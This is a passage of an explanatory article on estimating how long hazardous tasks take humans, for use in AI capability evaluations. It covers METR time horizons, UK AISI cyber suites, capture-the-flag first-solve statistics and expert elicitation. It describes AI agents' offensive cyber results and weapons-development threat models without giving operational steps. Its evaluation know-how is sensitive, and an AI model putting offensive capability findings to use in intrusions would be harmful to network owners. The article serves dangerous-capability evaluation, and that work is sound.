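# Estimating How Long Hazardous Tasks Take When No One May Be Timed Doing Them

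## Why some task times have to be estimated

Evaluators of AI systems often express a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. This unit is appealing because most people have a feel for the difference between a ten-minute job and a week's project, while few have a feel for a benchmark score. For ordinary work, measuring that time mostly takes money. For example, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a task in which an engineer writes a script to convert data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. Evaluators can time any number of engineers on that task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 56 minutes.

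Evaluators have at least as much reason to want a time for a step in developing a biological weapon as for a harmless task. Kwa and colleagues say that sufficiently capable AI systems could autonomously develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and many AI developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. But no one may hire microbiologists to carry out such a step and time them. The time has to be estimated from expert judgment, a harmless task that demands similar work, or statistical inference, and any of these estimates can be badly wrong.

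### Task times and the time horizon

A baseliner is a person whom evaluators time on a task to compare an AI system's performance with human effort. METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the AI system and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Evaluators use baseliners to find the task time, which is the working time that a specified kind of person needs to complete a specified task successfully. Choosing the kind of person is hard, and the choice can change the result several-fold. A task time is measured if it comes from timing people who did the task, and estimated if it comes from judgment, analogy or statistics without timing anyone on that task.

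METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If three engineers need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the ordinary average is 70 minutes and the geometric mean is 60, because the slowest attempt has less influence on it.

Task times then serve as the ruler for AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task time at which a system should succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. To find it, METR runs the system several times on every task in a set and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

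p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each AI system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the average slope on METR's own tasks is roughly 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of the task time lowers the number inside σ by about 0.6.

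If a system has a time horizon of one hour and that slope, a four-hour task lies two doublings above the horizon, so the number inside σ is −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 23%. A 15-minute task lies two doublings below the horizon, so the number is +1.2 and the predicted rate is 77%. The system's 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes.

The example also shows why a bad task time does harm. Suppose the four hours were an estimate, and an expert would actually have needed sixteen. The predicted success rate drops from 23% to 8%, so anyone who relied on the estimate has overrated the system's chance at that task by a factor of nearly three. If all the times in the set are half as long as they should be, every AI system's time horizon will also be half as long as it should be, because h and t enter the formula only through their ratio. The curve will fit exactly as well as before, so the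 mistake can't be detected from the AI results.

### What rules out a direct timing

For weapons work, the plainest obstacle is the law. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), explains that states joining the convention, in force since 1975, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a parallel undertaking. Both treaties bind states, so prosecuting a baseliner requires national criminal law. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a non-profit that works on treaty verification, explains that Article VII of the chemical convention obliges every member to adopt such law. Pakistan's ordinance, hosted by the human rights site Derechos, opens its ban with "No person shall". India's act, published by NACWC, the country's national authority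 for the convention, gives the force of law to the treaty's general obligations, which include not assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. Under that wording, the organisers of a timing study would risk prosecution as much as the people they timed.

Both conventions permit peaceful and protective work, so an evaluator might argue that timing a weapons step is protective. A private organisation with paid contractors would probably not want to test that argument in court. The exemption is still useful in practice, because people can lawfully practise a laboratory technique for its peaceful applications and be timed doing so.

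The law treats computer intrusion differently. Under statutes such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether an intrusion is a crime depends on whether it was authorised, and attacking a network with its owner's agreement is ordinary professional work. An evaluator who wants to time an intrusion can therefore build a network and give permission to attack it.

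Research ethics review would stop many studies that the law might allow. Review boards weigh a study's risks to participants, and often to others, against the value of what it would teach, and these studies would show only how long a task takes. A mistake with a dangerous pathogen or a toxic chemical can injure the baseliner and people who never agreed to take part, whereas a mistake in a programming task only wastes the baseliner's time. Even in METR's harmless tasks, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, which Kwa and colleagues say is partly to keep down the cost of human timings. In the most dangerous work, a single mistake can have serious consequences.

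A timing study can also create hazards that outlast it. METR records its baseliners' screens and voices so that reviewers can catch cheating, and it counts only successful attempts. Applied to a step in making a weapon, that procedure would leave a working product, a recording of how someone made it and a person who knows how to make it again. Evaluators who wanted a decent average would need to repeat this several times. Stopping each attempt just short of the end would remove some of the danger, but there would then be no completion time to record.

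### Full, partial and impossible timings

How much of a hazardous task can be timed depends on whether a harmless version of it exists and how much of the original task that version includes.

Many security tasks have a complete copy, so people can be timed on them without an unauthorised break-in. In a capture-the-flag competition, contestants look for a weakness in a system that the organisers built for the purpose and exploit it to retrieve a secret string. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 such challenges, lists the time the first human team took to solve each one, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These are the times of the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, so they don't show how long a typical expert would need. Evaluators have also run their own sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety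 researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts to measure time horizons for offensive tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the American research institute RAND reports giving novices and technically trained people up to eight hours on competition challenges.

Other tasks can be copied only in part. An evaluator can imitate a real company's network, but an attack on that company also involves defenders who notice things, alarms that force a change of plan, and long waits for a good moment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks known as cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that these have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Timing a person on such a range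 therefore measures only the technical steps. Weapons projects also contain ordinary parts, such as reading the scientific literature or analysing data, which a baseliner can do in a harmless setting. Someone still has to estimate how long the missing steps and the work of fitting everything together would take, and how often a late failure would force the person to start over.

Successfully completing any of the remaining steps would produce something forbidden, either a finished weapon or the knowledge that was the last thing needed to make one. A faithful copy of such a step would be as dangerous as the original, so all the task times for these steps have to be estimated.

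Records of real attacks are only a limited substitute for timing people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts malicious actors by how long they spend on planning and execution, from under 24 hours to six months or more. Its figures come from one dataset on preparations before an incident and another, from the security company Mandiant, on how long intruders stay inside a network. The paper treats both as proxies. The datasets also record elapsed time, whereas a task time is working time, so an intruder who spends three weeks inside a network may have worked for ten hours or two hundred.

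### How much already rests on estimates

Estimated times are common even where timing people is lawful. AISI calculates time horizons using its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. The full suite has 96 tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed human experts on "over a third" of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. So when AISI reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, most of the task times behind that figure are estimates. AISI also estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its best-known cyber range, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 hosts.

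METR's reliance on estimates appears to have grown. In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks (about 12%) had a researcher's estimate instead of a measured time. The set has since expanded to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of them, about 66 tasks, have an expert's estimate because valid timings were not available. The two counts may not use quite the same criteria, since Nguyen and Fithian include tasks on which too few people succeeded, but the difference is large.

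METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a researcher, sometimes after consulting an expert, estimates how long a task takes when nobody was asked to do it, nobody chose to, or nobody succeeded. The estimate can draw on test runs that did not follow the strict timing rules and on measured times for similar tasks. For a group of machine-learning research problems, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours, had people work for that long, and used their average score as the mark an AI system must reach.

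Time estimates can be even rougher for tasks outside METR's own set. To extend its method to mathematics contests, METR divided the 180 minutes allowed for a 15-question exam among the questions, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For some of the other benchmarks in that comparison, no human had been timed at all.

### Why longer tasks are worse

Estimates in these sets are concentrated among the longest tasks, and the first reason is cost. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which for a ten-minute task is less than an hour of professional labour. If a task takes 40 hours and half the people who try it fail, evaluators who want four successes must pay for eight attempts, or roughly 320 hours of work. That is about an eighth of the 2,529 hours of human effort that the original METR paper drew on for its entire set.

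People also fail long tasks more often, and a session in which nobody finishes yields no task time. Kwa and colleagues found that often fewer than half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. This was partly because of the incentives. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and the scheme rewarded those who guessed quickly or gave up early and moved on to something more profitable. Difficulty alone can also make most attempts fail. In RAND's study, most participants failed the harder challenges even with eight hours and an AI chatbot to help.

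Times for long tasks are doubtful even when a few people have been timed, and METR researchers have suspected errors in both directions. Kwa and colleagues think the times may be too short, because only people who finish count and slow workers tend to drop out. According to the later METR analysis, the longest times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated.

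The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have human timings. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five, so both models' time horizons depended heavily on these few tasks. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), most of METR's longer tasks also have no human timings, and a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much AI progress accelerated in 2025. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

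The gap is wider for weapons work, because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours and a serious weapons project can run for months. Even a step that someone could lawfully imitate may therefore take far longer than any task for which evaluators have reliable human times.

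## Specifying the task so that every expert estimates the same thing

Evaluators who can't time a step have to ask experts how long it would take. Two experts with the same view of the work can still give very different numbers, because each fills in details that the question left open. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 software developers to estimate the hours they would need for four programming jobs, and then asked what they had meant by an estimate. 37% had given the time they would need if they met no serious problems, 27% the most likely time, 9% a time they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5% a time they were as likely to exceed as not. Most of the remaining 22% found it hard to say. Even the 166 developers from a single company disagreed in much the same proportions.

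Before asking for a number, then, an evaluator has to settle:

- how skilled the person is, and how familiar with this particular task
- which tools and AI systems the person may use
- when the clock starts and stops, and whether it runs during waiting
- what counts as success, and what happens to failed attempts
- which summary of the possible times the expert should report

### Skill and familiarity

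Familiarity can matter more than anything else on the list. Kwa and colleagues took real issues (requests to fix a fault or make a small change) from one of METR's internal code repositories and compared how long the code's maintainers and outside contractors took to complete them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Score of contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
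| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Four issues are too few to establish a reliable ratio. But the contractors were skilled professionals who often lacked only knowledge of the tools and techniques this code used. Two experts could therefore give estimates that differ more than tenfold just because one pictured a maintainer and the other a contractor.

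For comparison with AI systems, the outsider's time seems better. The contractors' times roughly predicted the AI systems' success rates on these issues, while the maintainers' times predicted them badly. Issue 11, which only required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the AI systems failed all 30 attempts at it.

The effect of general skill varies widely with the task. In *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, experts spent about 13 seconds on easy chess problems, intermediate players 41 and novices 81, counting wrong answers as well as right ones. The gap was much smaller in *Towards a Multimodal Model of Cognitive Workload Through Synchronous Optical Brain Imaging*, where trained operators completed a routine sequence in 444 seconds on average and novices in 560. When the same people had to find the cause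 of a system error, 63% of the trained operators succeeded and every novice failed. Experts cannot give a number for how long a novice would take on a task like that, so they need a way to answer that the novice would not finish.

Job titles don't specify skill precisely enough. *AgentTime* (2026) asked AI models to predict how long people would need for various tasks, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the predictions by only about 3%. Human estimators may also make little distinction between such labels. METR acknowledges in its January 2026 note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its own baseliners. A usable description states how many years the person has practiced, which techniques they have used, and whether they have done this task or a similar one before.

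### Experts estimating for novices

Many threat models concern someone less skilled than the expert who supplies the estimate. In Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), people predicted how long beginners would need to learn operations on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. The more expert the predictors were, the more they underestimated the beginners' times, according to *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, a post on the blog of the training company OpenSesame.

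Hinds asked experts to remember their own first attempts and gave them a list of difficulties that beginners commonly meet, but neither remedy helped. OpenSesame adds that the experts divided the job into as many steps as the beginners did, but misjudged how hard each step would be. If so, asking an expert to list the steps first would not have exposed the mistake.

In a voicemail study described in *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), highly experienced people were even more optimistic than novices about how long novices would take. People with intermediate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they remembered the difficulties better. In four experiments reported in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, people studied trivia questions and then estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge also distorted their estimates.

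This evidence suggests recruiting some estimators who are close to the specified level, or who have recently trained people at that level, though it doesn't show how large the error would be for laboratory work that lasts weeks. Another option is to ask experts how long they would take themselves, then multiply by the ratio of novice to expert times on harmless tasks. This is unreliable because the ratio depends on the task. The operators' routine sequence would give a ratio of about 1.3, which would have been useless for the fault that no novice could find.

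### Tools, the clock and waiting

Rules about tools have to be specific, especially now that people do so much of their work with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, used 24 human baseliners with research experience directly related to their tasks. It gave them all the same AI coding assistant, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same limits on time and computing power, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. If a question allowed only "AI assistance" without naming a system or its permitted uses, each expert would have to imagine a different system, and their estimates would become outdated as the systems improved.

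METR's rules on AI tools differ between groups of tasks. It discards attempts at its general software tasks if the baseliner used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI tools on its eight-hour machine-learning problems. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores on those problems.

When the clock starts can matter as much as the tools. Before beginning their tasks, the TasteVal baseliners spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, guided only by a high-level summary of the problem. An expert who counts that preparation could add one or two working days to the estimate. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For METR's shortest tasks, which take seconds, the timer therefore starts only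 after the person has read the general instructions.

In weapons work, preparation could include learning a field, finding a workplace and obtaining equipment, and any of these might take longer than the technical step. Whoever writes the question has to specify whether the task includes them. If it doesn't, someone should estimate them separately, because a real project would still require them.

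Waiting causes a similar confusion. A baker may work on a sourdough loaf for an hour and wait most of a day for it to rise, so one baker may say the loaf takes an hour and another may say it takes a day. Laboratory work has many such pauses. Working time excludes hours when the person is free to do something else, but includes time spent watching equipment that needs attention. Elapsed time is worth asking for as well, since it affects how long the authorities have to notice a project.

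### Success and failed attempts

The success criterion has to come first because it determines when a task counts as finished. METR's maintainers scored each solution as they would a colleague's work: 1.0 if they could use it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could use it, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The contractor on issue 8 spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25. If success means a usable solution, the contractor had not finished, and the true task time is longer. Issue 8 is also the low end of the finding that contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. Without it, the range is roughly 14 to 18.

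A criterion also has to mean the same thing to different judges. When several maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, whereas contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. Experts who imagine the finished product will probably agree less than people who can inspect it, so a numerical criterion is better than a word like "working" or "adequate".

Failed attempts are harder to handle because there are several defensible ways to count them. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after 6 and 8 hours, and two give up after 10. METR's method uses only the successes, whose geometric mean is 6.9 hours. An evaluator could instead treat each failure as evidence that the person needed more than 10 hours. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for events that had not yet happened when observation stopped, is based on this idea. The median for all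 four people is then somewhere above 8 hours.

If a person must keep trying until they succeed, the time a task takes may also include failed attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a person fails (1 − p)/p times on average before the first success. If successful attempts average 7 hours and failed ones 10 hours, the expected total is 7 + 10 = 17 hours when p is one half and 7 + 30 = 37 hours when p is one quarter. The calculation assumes that people learn nothing from failing, which is too pessimistic for most work, but it shows how much honest answers to the same question can differ.

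METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts at its general software tasks after removing failures and attempts that broke the rules. It removed failures partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. But METR accepts in its January note that survival analysis would lengthen its measured times, which fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that the times for long tasks are too short. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the time-horizon curve to the baseliners themselves, with failures included, the baseliners' time horizon was only about 1.5 hours. They consider this figure artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to give up early.

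There is little data for correcting the longest times. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's expanded task set, has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of them have measured times, even though one success is enough for a task to count as measured. The same paper notes that METR's speed bonuses push its times below what a typical person would need. Experts should therefore be told whether to imagine someone working fast for a bonus or at an ordinary pace.

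### Median, mean or most likely time

Even with all of this settled, different people will take different times, and the expert has to compress that variation into one number. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. On the ordinary scale such times have a long tail to the right, because a task can take far longer than usual but can't take less than zero. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

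most likely time = exp(μ − σ²)

median = geometric mean = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

If the times people take on a task are lognormal with a median of 4 hours and σ = 1, the mean is 4·exp(0.5), or about 6.6 hours, because a few people are very slow. The most likely time is 4·exp(−1), about 1.5 hours, and 90% of people finish within 4·exp(1.28), about 14.4 hours. Four experts who agreed completely about this task could report 1.5, 4, 6.6 and 14.4 hours if they interpreted the question differently, as Jørgensen's developers did.

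A σ of 1 is not an extreme assumption. METR estimated in its January note that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise its average times by about 25%. That would imply a σ of about 0.67 if every task had many successful attempts, and about 0.94 if each had only two, because the geometric mean of so few times is too high on average.

Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median suits a comparison with METR's task times, which are geometric means, because the two are equal when times are log-normal. The mean is better for adding up the steps of a project, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with a drive to work whose most likely time is 30 minutes, whose median is 37 and whose mean is 40. Over 200 trips, adding the most likely times gives 6,000 minutes and adding the medians gives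 7,400, but the real total will be close to 8,000. Similarly, the medians of five steps like the one above add up to 20 hours, but the expected total is 33.

People find the mean hard to judge, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that they tend to underestimate it when a distribution has a long right tail. It is easier to ask for the median and the time within which 90% of people would finish, then calculate the mean from those. For log-normal times, σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 90% time to the median, divided by 1.28. This σ describes how much people differ from one another, so the elicitation session must include separate questions about how unsure the expert is of the median.

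### A model task statement

The statement below describes a school-style experiment on how temperature affects the rate at which baker's yeast produces gas. It specifies every choice on the list.

| Choice | Wording for the experts |
|---|---|
| Person | A biology graduate with two years of laboratory work who has never done an experiment with yeast |
| Tools | An ordinary teaching laboratory, textbooks and web search, but no AI systems and no help from colleagues |
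| Start | The person opens a one-page brief, with all materials already on the bench |
| End | The person hands in a graph and a one-page report |
| Success | Results for five temperatures, each from three runs that agree to within 10% |
| Failed attempts | The person may start again, and time spent on failed runs counts, up to a limit of 40 working hours |
| Waiting | Leave out time when the person could do something else, and give the elapsed time separately |
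| Pace | Normal working speed, with no bonus for finishing early |

The question then reads: "Imagine 100 such people. After how many working hours will 50 of them have succeeded? After how many will 90 have succeeded? How many will not have succeeded by the limit?" An expert who expects most to fail can answer "never" to the first part. The last part lets evaluators see how far the answer might differ from a METR-style time, which would leave out the failures.

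### Describing a hazardous task

The yeast statement gives the person's skills, what they start with and what they must produce. It omits how to do the experiment, which an experienced biologist can supply. Kwa and colleagues define METR's tasks by written instructions, starting resources and a scoring rule. For a hazardous task, an evaluator can reduce the instructions to a bare goal and describe the resources and the scoring rule only in general terms. For an intrusion, the statement might specify only that the person has an ordinary employee's account on a company network of 20 machines and must obtain a copy of a file that only administrators can read, which would not help anyone get the file.

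Weapons work needs more caution, because even a list of required outputs can reveal which step is the obstacle. Organisers can use a code for that step in anything they publish and give the fuller description only to vetted experts.

They can also describe what makes the work difficult without explaining how it is done. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties that make real work messier than a test. Two of these are whether the task uses up a limited resource that the person can't easily replace, and whether the person can easily return to the starting state. A third is whether a worker at the 20th percentile of people with the right background has more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the task. All three affect how long a project would take, and experts can be told the answers without learning the method.

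If the task statement leaves out the method, experts may imagine different ones. Organisers can check for this by asking each expert how many stages they assumed, how many of those involve waiting, and how late a failure could become apparent. If one expert assumed three stages and another twelve, they estimated different tasks, and the organisers should rewrite the statement before combining any estimates.

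## Timing permitted versions of intrusion work

Once a task is specified, the best way to find out how long it takes is to time people doing it. For computer intrusion, evaluators can do this in three main settings where people attack computers with the owner's permission.

| Setting | What evaluators time | Who takes part | What an unauthorised attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | How long a team takes to submit the secret string | Anyone who registers, from casual players to professionals | Choosing a target, with no promise that it has a weakness |
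| Simulated network | How long a person takes to reach a set goal | Recruited novices or professionals | Defenders, ordinary users and penalties for being noticed |
| Authorised penetration test | What a person finds in a fixed number of working hours | Hired security professionals | Defenders who block the intruder, and the risk of arrest |

In all three, an authorised attacker doesn't have to hide or wait for a safe moment, so the measured time is probably shorter than the same person would need for a real attack. But the rules can also lengthen the measured time, since a ban on destructive actions may rule out a quicker route.

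### First-solve times in competitions

Competitions supply the most data, including the times of the first teams to solve each Cybench challenge. These times rank challenges by difficulty quite well. When Stanford CRFM tested eight AI models in 2024, most attempts at challenges first solved in 11 minutes or less succeeded, and no model solved one that had taken teams longer without hints.

As task times they are much less satisfactory, because they describe the winner of a large race. Of the 40 challenges, 17 come from a competition with 4,493 teams and 12 from contests with 981. Suppose n teams attempt a challenge and their times are log-normal with median m and spread σ. If F(t) is the share of teams that finish within time t, the chance that all n teams take longer than t is (1 − F(t))ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the typical time of the fastest team:

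t = m·exp(−zσ), where Φ(−z) = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For a challenge that takes the median team four hours, the formula gives:

| Teams attempting | z | Fastest time if σ = 0.5 | Fastest time if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 113 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 100 | 2.46 | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 49 minutes | 10 minutes |
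| 4,493 | 3.61 | 40 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

With a thousand teams, the first-solve time would be about a fifth of the median if teams are fairly alike, and about a twenty-fifth if they differ as much as in the earlier examples. The last row is an extreme case, because many registered teams never seriously try. In Cyber Apocalypse, a 2025 contest, only 3,994 of the 8,129 registered teams solved anything (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

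Multiplying every first-solve time by the same factor would not correct them, because fewer teams attempt the harder challenges. Suppose 1,000 teams try an easy challenge with a median solve time of one hour, and ten teams try a hard one with a median of ten hours. With σ = 1, the typical first-solve times are about 2.5 minutes and 2 hours 14 minutes. The hard challenge's first-solve time is more than fifty times the easy one's, although its median is only ten times as long.

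The winners also differ from a typical expert in what they already know. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research asked the fastest human teams in another 2025 contest how they had matched the speed of AI agents. The players credited their long experience in competitions and their familiarity with the standard techniques for such problems. This prior knowledge makes them more like METR's maintainers than its contractors.

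Team play also makes first-solve times harder to interpret, because teams may work on several problems in parallel or in sequence, as the software engineer Sean Peters notes in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). A team of four might submit the first correct answer two hours into a contest, giving a first-solve time of two hours. If all four worked on that challenge from the start, it took eight hours of labour. If one member started it at 1 hour 40 minutes, after finishing another challenge, it took 20 minutes. Cybench's longest time, nearly 25 hours, may well include sleep and work on other challenges, so for the hardest problems the error could run in the opposite direction from the one in the table.

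These errors can spread to tasks that never appeared in a recorded competition. Peters applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks and found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software engineering. Only the Cybench tasks had recorded times. Peters estimated the other times with help from an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points for the other competition tasks. In the comments on the post, Peters agreed that relying on the fastest teams could explain a significant part of the gap with METR's figure.

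### Timing the ordinary competitor

Competition platforms can estimate task times better if they record when each player starts. Hack The Box, the company that ran Cyber Apocalypse, rates a challenge by how long the median participant takes from first opening its files to submitting the answer. Using that measure, Petrov and Volkov found that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that take a median participant about an hour. That one-hour figure is ten times the one Peters reported a few months later.

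One would expect a large difference in this direction when one researcher uses the fastest team's time and the others use the median, but that choice can't explain the whole difference. Peters gave each model one attempt and no more than 25 actions on the competition tasks, whereas the strongest of the four agents in Cyber Apocalypse came from an outside team that had spent about 500 hours developing it.

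The median measure still counts meals, sleep and any time a player spends on other challenges after opening the files. It also leaves out everyone who never submits an answer. Researchers must also decide which competitors count as experts, since an open contest attracts beginners as well as professionals. Petrov and Volkov tried different leaderboard cut-offs and found that the time horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude.

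Skill can matter much more for an individual challenge. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) lists solution times by level of experience for five challenges. On one of them, beginners averaged 3 hours, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts 37 minutes. The groups are tiny, and three of the five challenges have no beginner time, so an average of the beginners' times would cover only the challenges that beginners could solve.

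Contestants in recent competitions may have had help from AI, which makes their times less reliable as a measure of human speed. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median recorded solve came 1,564 minutes into the contest in 2024 and 827 minutes into it in 2026. The company warns against reading this as a 47% gain in skill, because the challenges and the design of the contest changed too. Contests are better sources of human times if they keep human-only teams separate or are old enough that AI tools could have made little difference.

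### Simulated networks

A competition challenge usually isolates one problem, but a real intrusion requires solving many in sequence. Evaluators can build a test network, called a range, on which a person must complete the whole sequence, but they have seldom timed anyone doing so. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step range, for which the human time is only an estimate, and a shorter range with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

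Adding defenders to such a network would make it more realistic but the measured time harder to interpret. RAND recommends tests with active defenders, but notes that they are much more complicated and expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A task statement would then have to specify the defenders as carefully as the attacker, because two evaluators with identical networks and equally skilled attackers could get very different times if one hired a better security team.

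### Professionals on a live network

Real networks have clutter that simulated ones lack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The researchers also ran several AI agents, including their own, ARTEMIS, which outscored nine of the ten professionals.

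Each professional received a flat $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and a computer set up to record the screen and log activity every two seconds. The researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours, spread over four days of access, whereas most commercial penetration tests last one to two weeks. Participants had to avoid destructive actions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged actions they would normally have blocked.

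The study fixed the time and measured what people achieved, so it doesn't give task times directly. The professionals each made between 3 and 13 valid findings in ten hours, or one every 46 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. But they were doing different tasks. Two weaknesses appeared in most people's reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. The scoring also rewarded technically complex findings, so some participants may have passed over quick ones.

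One result gives a rough upper limit on a task time. All ten participants found at least one critical weakness that gave administrator-level or system-level access to a machine. If fewer than 74% of such professionals could do this in ten hours, ten successes out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time. So the median time for a professional to gain that kind of access somewhere on this network, under these rules, is very probably below ten hours. One of the ten had done significant preparation before receiving the prepared computer, which slightly weakens the inference.

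Even with such detailed logs, it was hard to say how long anyone had worked. Lin and colleagues counted a person as active if they had typed within a three-minute window. The resulting times varied widely and did not correlate with success, because some people started an automated search and returned later for the results, while others worked by hand as it ran. Measuring time by keystrokes leaves out reading and thinking, but using all the time a person was logged in would include a good deal of waiting.

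### An experiment from 1993

In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues describe what they believed was the first experiment to collect data on how much effort it takes to break into a computer system. They wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, by estimating how long a system lasts before it fails. Elapsed time was unsuitable because a system might last a year only because nobody attacked it. They proposed measuring effort instead, a combination of the attacker's working time, skill, experience and other resources.

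The target was a university system of 22 workstations that other people were using during the experiment. The attackers were final-year computer engineering students with ordinary accounts, chosen for their interest in computers. Twenty-two people came to the briefing and 13 took part. The organisers hoped each would work for three to five days. They set no deadline at first because they feared it would make people behave unnaturally, but activity fell so low that they announced one, and the experiment ended after seven weeks.

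The students filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of successful breaches, almost half of them in the first few days. The timings were less useful than the organisers had hoped. Some students counted as one attack what others reported as two, some recorded their intentions but not the results, and some work went unreported. Automatic logs captured more than 73,000 commands, but software had issued most of them, and the students also used computers that the logs did not cover. One program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, and its running time gives little indication of how long its owner was working.

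Using data from later experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) propose a simple model in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, in which an attacker passes through three phases. In the first, the attacker is learning about the system and has little chance of success. In the second, the attacker tries standard attacks and is much more likely to succeed. In the third, those attacks have run out, and success is unlikely again while the attacker has to invent something new. The times between breaches in the second phase fitted an exponential distribution, which means the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attacker has already worked.

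If the model is right, the measured time depends heavily on when the clock starts, because someone who already knows the system skips the learning phase. The model also gives a reason not to extrapolate from a run of early successes, since people who haven't succeeded by the end of the standard phase are much less likely to succeed after it.

### When most people do not finish

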